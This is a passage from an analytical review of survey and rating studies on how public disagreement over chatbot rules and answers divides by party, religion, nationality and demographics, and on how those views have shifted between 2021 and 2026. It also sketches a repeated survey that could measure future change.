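Anthropic's vote can't show whether its two opinion groups match the American parties. Huang and colleagues did not recruit participants by party, and the survey company's tools did not cover race. The researchers also chose not to compare votes across demographic groups, partly to protect privacy and partly because they did not want to claim that their participants spoke for any group. Anthropic released anonymised demographics, so outsiders may be able to check whether the opinion groups differ in age or income, if they can link these details to the votes.

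Huang and colleagues still suggest that public participation in AI could "potentially transcend partisan divides", because their participants agreed so much. High agreement on a statement does limit how far apart the parties can be. If 84% of voters agree and voters are split equally between two parties, the gap is at most 32 points, with 100% agreement in one party and 68% in the other. But the reasoning doesn't extend to the contested statements, because an evenly split statement could have 50% support in both parties, or unanimous support in one and none in the other.

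The researchers also used opinion survey questions to compare the answers of the model trained on the public constitution with those of different groups of Americans. Compared with the model trained on Anthropic's own rules, its answers did not shift toward liberals or conservatives. They were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, probably because the model declined to give an opinion more often. The public constitution contains only rules that both opinion groups supported, so a partisan lean would have been surprising even if the groups had matched the parties perfectly.

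Opinion groups lined up with party to some extent in the American consultation on regulating AI. The larger group, which favoured regulation, included a higher proportion of Democrats and independents, but the size of the difference is not specified. Government regulation of companies is also a familiar partisan question, so the same split may not appear on questions that aren't, such as how a chatbot should answer a question about grief.

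For ratings of actual answers, the best evidence on political orientation is more recent. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They took the answers from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see potentially problematic ones. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The researchers then estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant:

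| Group | Compared with | Significant differences in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27.9% more sensitive, 27% more emotionally aware |
| Black participants | White participants | 58% more sensitive, 44% more emotionally aware |
| Men | Women | 18% less toxic, 20.9% less biased |
| People aged 51–60 | Younger participants | 40.6% less helpful |

Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on toxicity, helpfulness or stereotypical bias. They did on two other qualities, but race made a bigger difference than politics on both.

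These percentages are probably changes in odds, as is usual for this kind of statistical model, so the gaps in percentage points are smaller. If half of liberals called an answer sensitive, a 27.9% increase in the odds would mean that 56% of conservatives did. That 6-point gap corresponds to a between-group share of less than 1%. The 58% difference between Black and White participants would be a gap of about 11 points and a share of just over 1%, if the groups were equally large.

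However, these averages cover many different answers, so they can hide a partisan split. For example, liberals might give +3 to an answer that supports letting trans women compete in women's sports and −3 to one that opposes it, while conservatives do the reverse. Each answer would divide the two groups as sharply as in the worked example, but both groups' averages would be 0. The lack of a political effect on helpfulness could therefore mean either that liberals and conservatives found the same answers helpful or that each side liked different ones. Ali and colleagues had about three raters per answer, too few to tell which is true for any single answer.

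The researchers measured how much raters in the same group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Liberals scored 0.39 and conservatives 0.33. Women and men both scored 0.38, although each group presumably included liberals and conservatives. Raters who shared a political orientation thus agreed about as little as raters who shared only a gender. This is better evidence than the averages that most disagreement is within political camps, because differences in opposite directions can't cancel out as they can in an average. However, it covers only toxicity, which people may judge by more personal standards than they apply to political arguments.

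Ali and colleagues also report disagreement in 85.3% of cases, but they counted any difference in ratings, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random on a five-point scale would disagree by this measure 96% of the time. The figure shows that raters seldom gave identical ratings, but not that they took opposite sides.

Small average differences can still matter to a developer. When Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings of one group at a time, the models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Another model did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Training on one group's feedback can evidently change a chatbot's behaviour, even if knowing a rater's politics hardly helps to predict that person's ratings.

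### Religion

In PRISM, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists, and they disagreed about the answers. Kirk and colleagues don't report that believers and non-believers preferred different kinds of answer, though religion is the division one would most expect to find, since the study recorded participants' faith and religion was among the most popular subjects.

Fourteen people could in principle be enough to show a split by religion. If all of them had scored the same answer and the seven believers had given the seven highest scores, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 3,432. But each answer had very few raters. Only three people scored the answer "yes", one high and two low. Even if the high score came from a believer and the low ones from non-believers, a lone believer among three raters would give the highest score a third of the time by chance.

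A researcher could group all the answers to these 14 prompts by whether they affirm God's existence, deny it, describe several views or decline to comment, and then compare how people of different faiths scored each group. They could do the same for the 441 opening messages on religion and spirituality, but those questions vary so much that a difference in scores might come from the questions.

Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey has many more judgements but doesn't settle the question either. They matched each national sample to the population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race, but not by faith. People who chose traditional answers may well be more religious than those who chose secular ones, but the published results compare countries and individuals rather than believers and non-believers.

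Few results are broken down by religion. One exception is the set of American policy guidelines that won broad support in every religious group. This support shows that religious groups can agree on some rules, but it doesn't show which other rules might divide them.

Disputes about chatbots could plausibly follow religious lines, but this is almost untested. A believer and an atheist might both prefer a chatbot that describes several views about God, and two believers might disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss God at all.

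### Nation

The evidence on nationality is much stronger, and it goes against what decades of research on values would suggest. The two dimensions in Zhang and colleagues' survey, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression, come from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Inglehart and Welzel based the dimensions on World Values Survey questions, such as how important God is in people's lives, whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, and how proud people are of their country. Answers to these questions differ a great deal between countries.

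Zhang and colleagues thought the dimensions might not carry over to chatbots, so they ran their own survey. YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The distributions of preferences looked similar in all five countries. The two dimensions did not explain differences between countries, but people within each country varied a lot on both.

Chance accounts for some of the variation within countries, but it can't explain the similarity between countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average of 3,000 people's answers has a standard error of at most 0.01, so the survey would easily have detected a gap of 0.05 between two countries.

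Translation errors are also unlikely to explain why the distributions look alike across countries. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and about half of the Indian participants chose to read them in Hindi. A bad translation could have hidden a difference in one country, but it would be a strange coincidence if errors in four languages had all made the distributions look like the American one.

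Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries look alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political, such as requests for a funny wedding toast, a summary of the events of 2020 or ways to overcome stage fright. This seems right, since people who disagree about whether abortion is justifiable may still agree on productivity tips, and a country with many religious people may have few who want religion in their travel advice.

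The choice of answers may also have made the countries look more alike. A model wrote the answers, and the researchers picked sets in which the options seemed about equally plausible. A plausible traditional answer about stage fright is likely to be mild, perhaps mentioning family support, and a secular reader could easily prefer it. Bolder answers might have separated the countries more. The researchers chose these two dimensions because they had best distinguished individuals in a smaller study of about 200 people per country. That choice made large differences between people more likely, but it doesn't explain why the countries were alike.

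The five countries were similar on ordinary requests, but this doesn't show that they would be similar on abortion or national conflicts. Repeating the survey in the same countries with answers about abortion would directly test whether the everyday prompts explain the similarity. If the countries then differed, that would show that national differences depend on the subject.

Ali and colleagues' study, whose prompts were about gender, provides limited evidence on whether the splits follow politics or nationality. Its model included country, but the significant effects it reports involve gender, age, politics and race, with none for Germans compared with Americans. Germany and the United States are both rich and Western, so comparing them is a weak test of national differences.

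PRISM, by contrast, seems to show a split by region, because people in different regions ranked the 21 models differently. Kirk and colleagues built the rankings from head-to-head comparisons, in which a model gains more from beating a strong rival than a weak one. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model from Meta was seven places lower in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral was seven places higher in Africa.

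These shifts are weak evidence of national values. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 participants produced very different results, with the top ten models almost equally likely to do well. When models are that close, a few ratings can move one of them several places. The three examples are also among the largest shifts for 21 models in several regions, and with that many comparisons, some large shifts are likely to arise by chance.

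Even a real shift might have nothing to do with nationality, because people in different places talk about different things and a model can be better at recipes than at politics. The regions are also crude. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe PRISM's African participants as coming from only one country, so the Mistral model's success in "Africa" may hold only for that country.

### Who raises which subject

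Kirk and colleagues' regressions provide firmer evidence that social groups differ in the topics of their opening messages. Of the coefficients for participants' traits, such as gender, birth region and religion, 11% were significant at the 99% level. If the traits made no difference, about 1% would be significant by chance, so some of the differences are real. The other 89% of the coefficients could be zero or too small to detect.

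Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. This may be partly because the US Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion the year before. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people, and Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants.

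These results don't show who disagrees with whom. Americans may ask about abortion more often because they are more divided over it, or because it is in their news. An American and a Kenyan who both ask for the arguments on each side might score an answer the same. A topic can also look less divisive in one group than in another simply because fewer people in the first group raised it.

People from different backgrounds also often asked the same things. Kirk and colleagues looked at small sets of very similar prompts and measured how mixed the people who wrote them were, counting combinations of traits. In 84% of the sets, the writers were at least as mixed as a random draw of participants would be. Many of these sets are tiny, and three people seldom share the same combination of gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion, so a weak tendency for similar people to ask similar questions could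 go unnoticed. But if only believers had asked about God, or only Europeans about immigration, the larger sets should have shown it.

### Traits and the two contested values

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined who took each side in the two main disputes in PRISM participants' instructions, human-likeness and guardrails. Their broad regressions counted people with mixed views as opponents, and their strict ones left those people out.

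In the broad version, men who mentioned guardrails were about 26 percentage points less likely than others to favour them. In the strict version, the gap was 21 points and fell just short of statistical significance. People who described themselves as very familiar with language models were also less favourable to guardrails, by 23 or 24 points, and this gap was significant in both versions. Perhaps people who use chatbots a lot have run into more refusals.

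The largest gap was over human-likeness. In the broad version, participants from Germanic Europe were 63 points less likely to favour it than those from English-speaking countries. In the strict version, they were 43 points less likely than other participants. The 95% confidence interval for the 63-point gap is 24 to 100 points, which suggests that very few people from Germanic Europe raised the subject. Students were 33 points less favourable to human-likeness in the strict version, but the broad version shows no clear effect.

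Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance and say their results should be used only to generate them. The two broad regressions contain 76 coefficients, of which five are significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about four. The results for men and for Germanic Europe have the lowest *p*-values (0.009 and 0.002), so they are the best candidates for a follow-up. But the researchers used the same data to decide which categories to merge, which makes low *p*-values easier to get.

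Neither dispute showed a clear pattern by age, education or region as a whole. But with 162 and 229 people, only very large differences could have shown up reliably, so moderate ones may exist. The regressions also left out religion and ethnicity, although PRISM recorded both. They did not include party either, because PRISM did not record it.

The two regressions don't show whether the men who oppose guardrails also oppose human-likeness, because each covers only one dispute. Men were not significantly less favourable to human-likeness, so that result gives no reason to think the two disputes share a gender divide.

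### Whether most disagreement lies within groups

Several differences support the view that social divisions matter. Liberals and conservatives rated some qualities of answers differently, as did Black and White participants. People in different regions raised different subjects, and views on regulating AI were related to party in at least one American consultation.

Kirk and colleagues also showed that it can matter which group a developer listens to. They simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everyone, then measured how well the others had liked it. When only American men chose, Americans overall tended to fare worse than when a representative sample did. When only White Americans chose, the population as a whole fared slightly better, but people who were not White fared worse.

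Direct comparisons of people who share a trait suggest that most disagreement lies within groups. Zhang and colleagues found large differences within all five countries and hardly any between them. In Ali and colleagues' study, people with the same politics agreed little about toxicity, and DICES raters of the same age, education, gender or race agreed about as little as raters in general. Kirk and colleagues found something similar for overall preferences. In their American sample, the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three random rivals.

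Some of this disagreement is noise, which counts as variation within groups and makes the differences between groups look less important than they are. But accounting for noise is unlikely to reverse the conclusion. If the true gap between liberals and conservatives on sensitivity is 6 points, halving the variation within each group would raise the share of variation that lies between them from about 0.4% to about 0.8%. For everyday requests, safety judgements and the general tone of answers, most disagreement is almost certainly within parties and countries.

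Answers that take a side on abortion, immigration or a national conflict would probably divide people by party and country, because parties and countries already disagree about the underlying issues. The datasets with the best information about participants mostly avoid such answers or have too few people rating each one. The low between-group shares could therefore result from which answers people had to judge.

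PARETO may be the best source for this question because it has approval ratings for answers on political issues. Balanced answers can win fairly broad approval from opposing camps, so differences between groups may account for a large share of the disagreement over one-sided answers and a small share over balanced answers on the same subject. A single figure for "abortion" would therefore mean little.

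Whether the splits follow party, religion or nation matters for developers who want to adapt a chatbot to its users. Suppose a contested criterion divides people as in the first worked example, with a between-group share of 26%. A single rule for everyone would go against half of them, and a separate rule for each party would reduce that to 27%. If 60% of one party and 40% of the other agree with a rule, separate rules would still go against 40%. In both cases, asking users what they want would work better than guessing from their party or country.

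The evidence is also limited because PRISM included only English speakers. Outside English-speaking countries, people who speak English are probably better educated and more exposed to American and British media than their neighbours, which could make countries look more alike than they are. Among participants who mentioned human-likeness, those who described their English as fluent viewed it more favourably than others did, so the language requirement may also affect which side appears larger. The five-country survey used local languages and still found the countries alike, but only for requests that few people would argue about.

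## Whether the contested items change over time

Nobody seems to have asked the same public about the same chatbot rules in both 2023 and 2026, so there is no direct measure of how the contested items have changed. The lists from different years differ, but events in the news, chatbots doing new things, new questions from organisers, or a different group of respondents can change a list even if nobody changes their mind.

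### New events and new AI behaviour

News events can add a topic to the list. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM weeks after the war in Gaza began, which helps explain why the Israel–Palestine conflict formed its own cluster of 320 opening messages. A cluster needed at least 80 messages, so with fewer the conflict might have ended up in the broader cluster on wars. But the extra attention doesn't show that people disagreed about the conflict more than they had a year earlier.

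New abilities can also add contested items. Moderators left a proposal about AI reporting illegal activity out of Anthropic's vote as infeasible. A chatbot that can send emails could make such reports, so moderators might now keep the proposal, and voters might well split over it. The list would then gain a contested item even if people had always disagreed about informing on others.

The Collective Intelligence Project's findings on AI that acts on a user's behalf come from a single round of Global Dialogues, with 1,000 people from around 70 countries. The project also reports that 37% of participants in the 2025 dialogues agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. That item may be contested, depending on how many of the others disagreed, but without an earlier figure we can't tell whether opinion has changed.

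Companionship is a similar case. PRISM participants seldom mentioned it in 2023, but Global Dialogues later asked about it directly, and just over half accepted AI companions for lonely people. The Collective Intelligence Project also found that 90% worried about children becoming emotionally dependent on AI, while only 12.6% saw net risks in companionship for the elderly. People might have been just as divided in 2023 if someone had asked them, so the dispute may only look new.

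### New questions and different participants

Anthropic's vote, PRISM and CoVal don't form a single time series, because Americans voted on general rules in the first, while people from many countries scored answers in the second and rated criteria in the third. The first two are also from the same year, so the differences between them are unlikely to reflect a change in public opinion. For example, Anthropic's voters gave little support to the statement that AI should have emotion, while PRISM participants were divided over human-likeness. The wording explains this difference much better than a change in opinion within months, since many of the PRISM participants only wanted a chatbot that didn't sound like a robot.

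The choice of participants can reverse a trend. Pauketat and colleagues compared their usual AIMS sample with Americans on Prolific, from which PRISM also recruited, and the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for a ban on sentient AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 in the usual sample, but it was 57% on Prolific. A researcher who switched to Prolific in 2024 would have reported a 5-point fall instead of a 4-point rise.

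The same recruitment rule, such as the requirement in Anthropic's vote that people follow AI news, can select different people a few years later. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, though the question changed slightly for 2026. If organisers repeated the vote today with the same screening, they would probably admit a much broader group, and any change in the results could come from the newcomers.

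### When a rejected item becomes contested

A change in average opinion can make people either more or less divided. If everyone either supports or opposes a rule, an increase in support from 20% to 50% turns it from a rejected rule into a contested one, and the polarization index rises from 0.4 to 1. If support then rises another 30 points, to 80%, the index falls back to 0.4 and the rule has broad support.

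In Global Dialogues, 17% of participants found AI romantic partners acceptable. If that share grew to half, AI romantic partners would become one of the most contested items, even though the average person would have become more tolerant of them.

A ban on sentient AI still divides people, but less than it did in 2021. Support in the main AIMS samples rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 69% in November 2026. If everyone else opposed the ban, the index fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

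Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about trends in their data. Their percentages exclude people with no opinion, so support can appear to rise when opponents stop having an opinion. Still, four readings in the same direction are better evidence of change than any comparison between Anthropic's vote and CoVal.

AI welfare, by contrast, may have become more contested. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found surprisingly high moral concern for AI in the 2021 and 2023 waves, which had 3,500 respondents in total. The Sentience Institute reported in 2026 that people had come to care less about AI welfare. Support for welfare standards is now close to half, so declining concern has made the item more contested if support used to be well above that.

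### Surveys that repeat a question

The longest yearly series here is about feelings toward AI in general. Pew, an American polling organisation, asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) shuffles the first two options so that their order doesn't favour either. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned than excited:

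| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall increase came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became widely known. Overall concern has hardly changed since then, but only because changes among age groups cancelled out. Concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The gap between the youngest and oldest shrank from 19 points to 4, so age divides Americans less on this question than it did in 2023.

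Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows why the choice of years matters. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Comparing only 2025 and 2026 would suggest a sharp turn against AI, but the 2026 share is almost the same as in 2023. Gallup also found that young adults became more negative, from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, which makes it more likely that Pew's result for this group is real.

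These questions are a weak guide to disputes about chatbots, since people can become more worried about AI for reasons unrelated to its answers. McClain and Park report that the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, but someone who fears for their job may want the same answer from a chatbot about abortion as before.

Global Dialogues comes closer to the subject, but its seven rounds took place within about a year, and many of its questions were new each time. It did repeat some questions about trust. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their chatbots, and the project's summary of the whole year gives the same ranking. Both reports draw on the same series of dialogues, so their agreement is not independent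 evidence that trust was stable.

### Whether Americans' views of AI have become more partisan

Until 2025, the parties were becoming more alike in their concern about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, split Pew's yearly question by party, counting independents with the party they lean toward. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the share among Republicans fell from 59% to 50%, and the gap between the parties narrowed from 13 points to 1.

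This may have been a crossing point instead of a lasting agreement, because Democrats were becoming more concerned and Republicans less so. If both trends continued, the gap would reopen with Democrats as the more worried party. McClain and Park's 2026 results cover age but not party, so they can't confirm this. However, Pew Research Center also asked about confidence in government and companies, and those answers fit the idea:

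| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The gap over government is about as large as before, but it has reversed. The most likely reason is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one in January 2025, since people tend to trust a government run by their own party. The reversal may therefore have little to do with AI.

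The result for companies is stronger evidence of growing partisanship. Overall distrust was 59% in both years, but the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12. Even so, if the parties are equally large, a 12-point gap accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in answers.

Two other repeated polls suggest the same trend. The 2026 Axios Harris poll found that the parties had viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 but had since diverged, with Democrats more negative (The Washington Times, 2026). In a Fox News poll, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points in two years. The increase was 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it was probably smaller among Republicans.

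Gallup provides some evidence against a steadily widening gap. Republicans were the political group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but their trust fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group.

By September 2026, Democrats and Republicans differed widely on some questions about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

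In May, YouGov (2026) found a 9-point partisan gap on the speed of AI development, with 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans calling it too fast. AP-NORC later found a 22-point gap, but the difference isn't reliable evidence that the gap grew, because the two pollsters surveyed different people. Overall, 2% of YouGov's respondents thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% of AP-NORC's.

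Survey results can also change quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) tracks net favourability, the share with a favourable view of AI minus the share with an unfavourable one. Among Republicans, it was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in early October, shortly after President Trump hosted a summit with technology companies. The summit may have caused the rebound, but part of it could be chance. If each survey included 400 Republicans, chance alone would produce a swing of 13 points or more about one time in twenty.

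The repeated questions show that trust in AI companies has become more partisan since 2024, and the polls from September 2026 suggest that Democrats are now the more worried party. But Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. None of these polls covers what a chatbot should say, so they can't show whether disputes over its answers have also become more partisan.

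### A survey that could measure the change

To find out whether the contested items have changed, researchers would need to ask a representative sample of the same population about the same items every year. The items should include some that are now contested, such as ranking individual liberty against the common good, and some that most people reject or support. A survey of only contested items could show old disputes fading but not new ones appearing.

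The researchers would also have to reuse the exact text of any chatbot answers that people rate. If they collected new answers about abortion from the latest models each year, a change in ratings could reflect a change in people's views or in the answers. They could still add questions about new AI behaviour, as long as they kept these separate from the original items and repeated them in later years.

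Each round of the survey should include some of the same people. If support rises from 20% to 50%, separate samples can't show whether 30% of people became supporters or 40% did while 10% moved the other way. But people also change their answers for no lasting reason, as the kidney allocation study found. Asking a few hundred of them again after two or three weeks would show how much of the yearly movement comes from such changes. New participants in each round would help check whether taking the survey repeatedly had affected the returning ones.

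A thousand people per round would be enough for overall results, but not for tracking party differences. With about 400 supporters of each party, the gap between them would have to change by about 10 points for researchers to be reasonably sure the change wasn't due to chance. Detecting a 5-point change would take about four times as many people.

Anthropic's statements and votes are public, so researchers could ask a new sample of Americans, including people with and without an interest in AI news, to vote on the same 275 statements. Pew recruits from a standing panel, so some of its respondents have probably answered the question about concern in several years, and researchers could compare the same people's answers over time.

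OpenAI's follow-up to its own study nearly tested whether people's preferences change over time. Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants and showed them prompts they had already seen. For each prompt, participants ranked the answer that had been most popular the first time against two rewritten versions of it. Because only one of the three answers was old, nobody compared the same two answers twice. Including a second original answer would have shown whether people still preferred the same one of the two.
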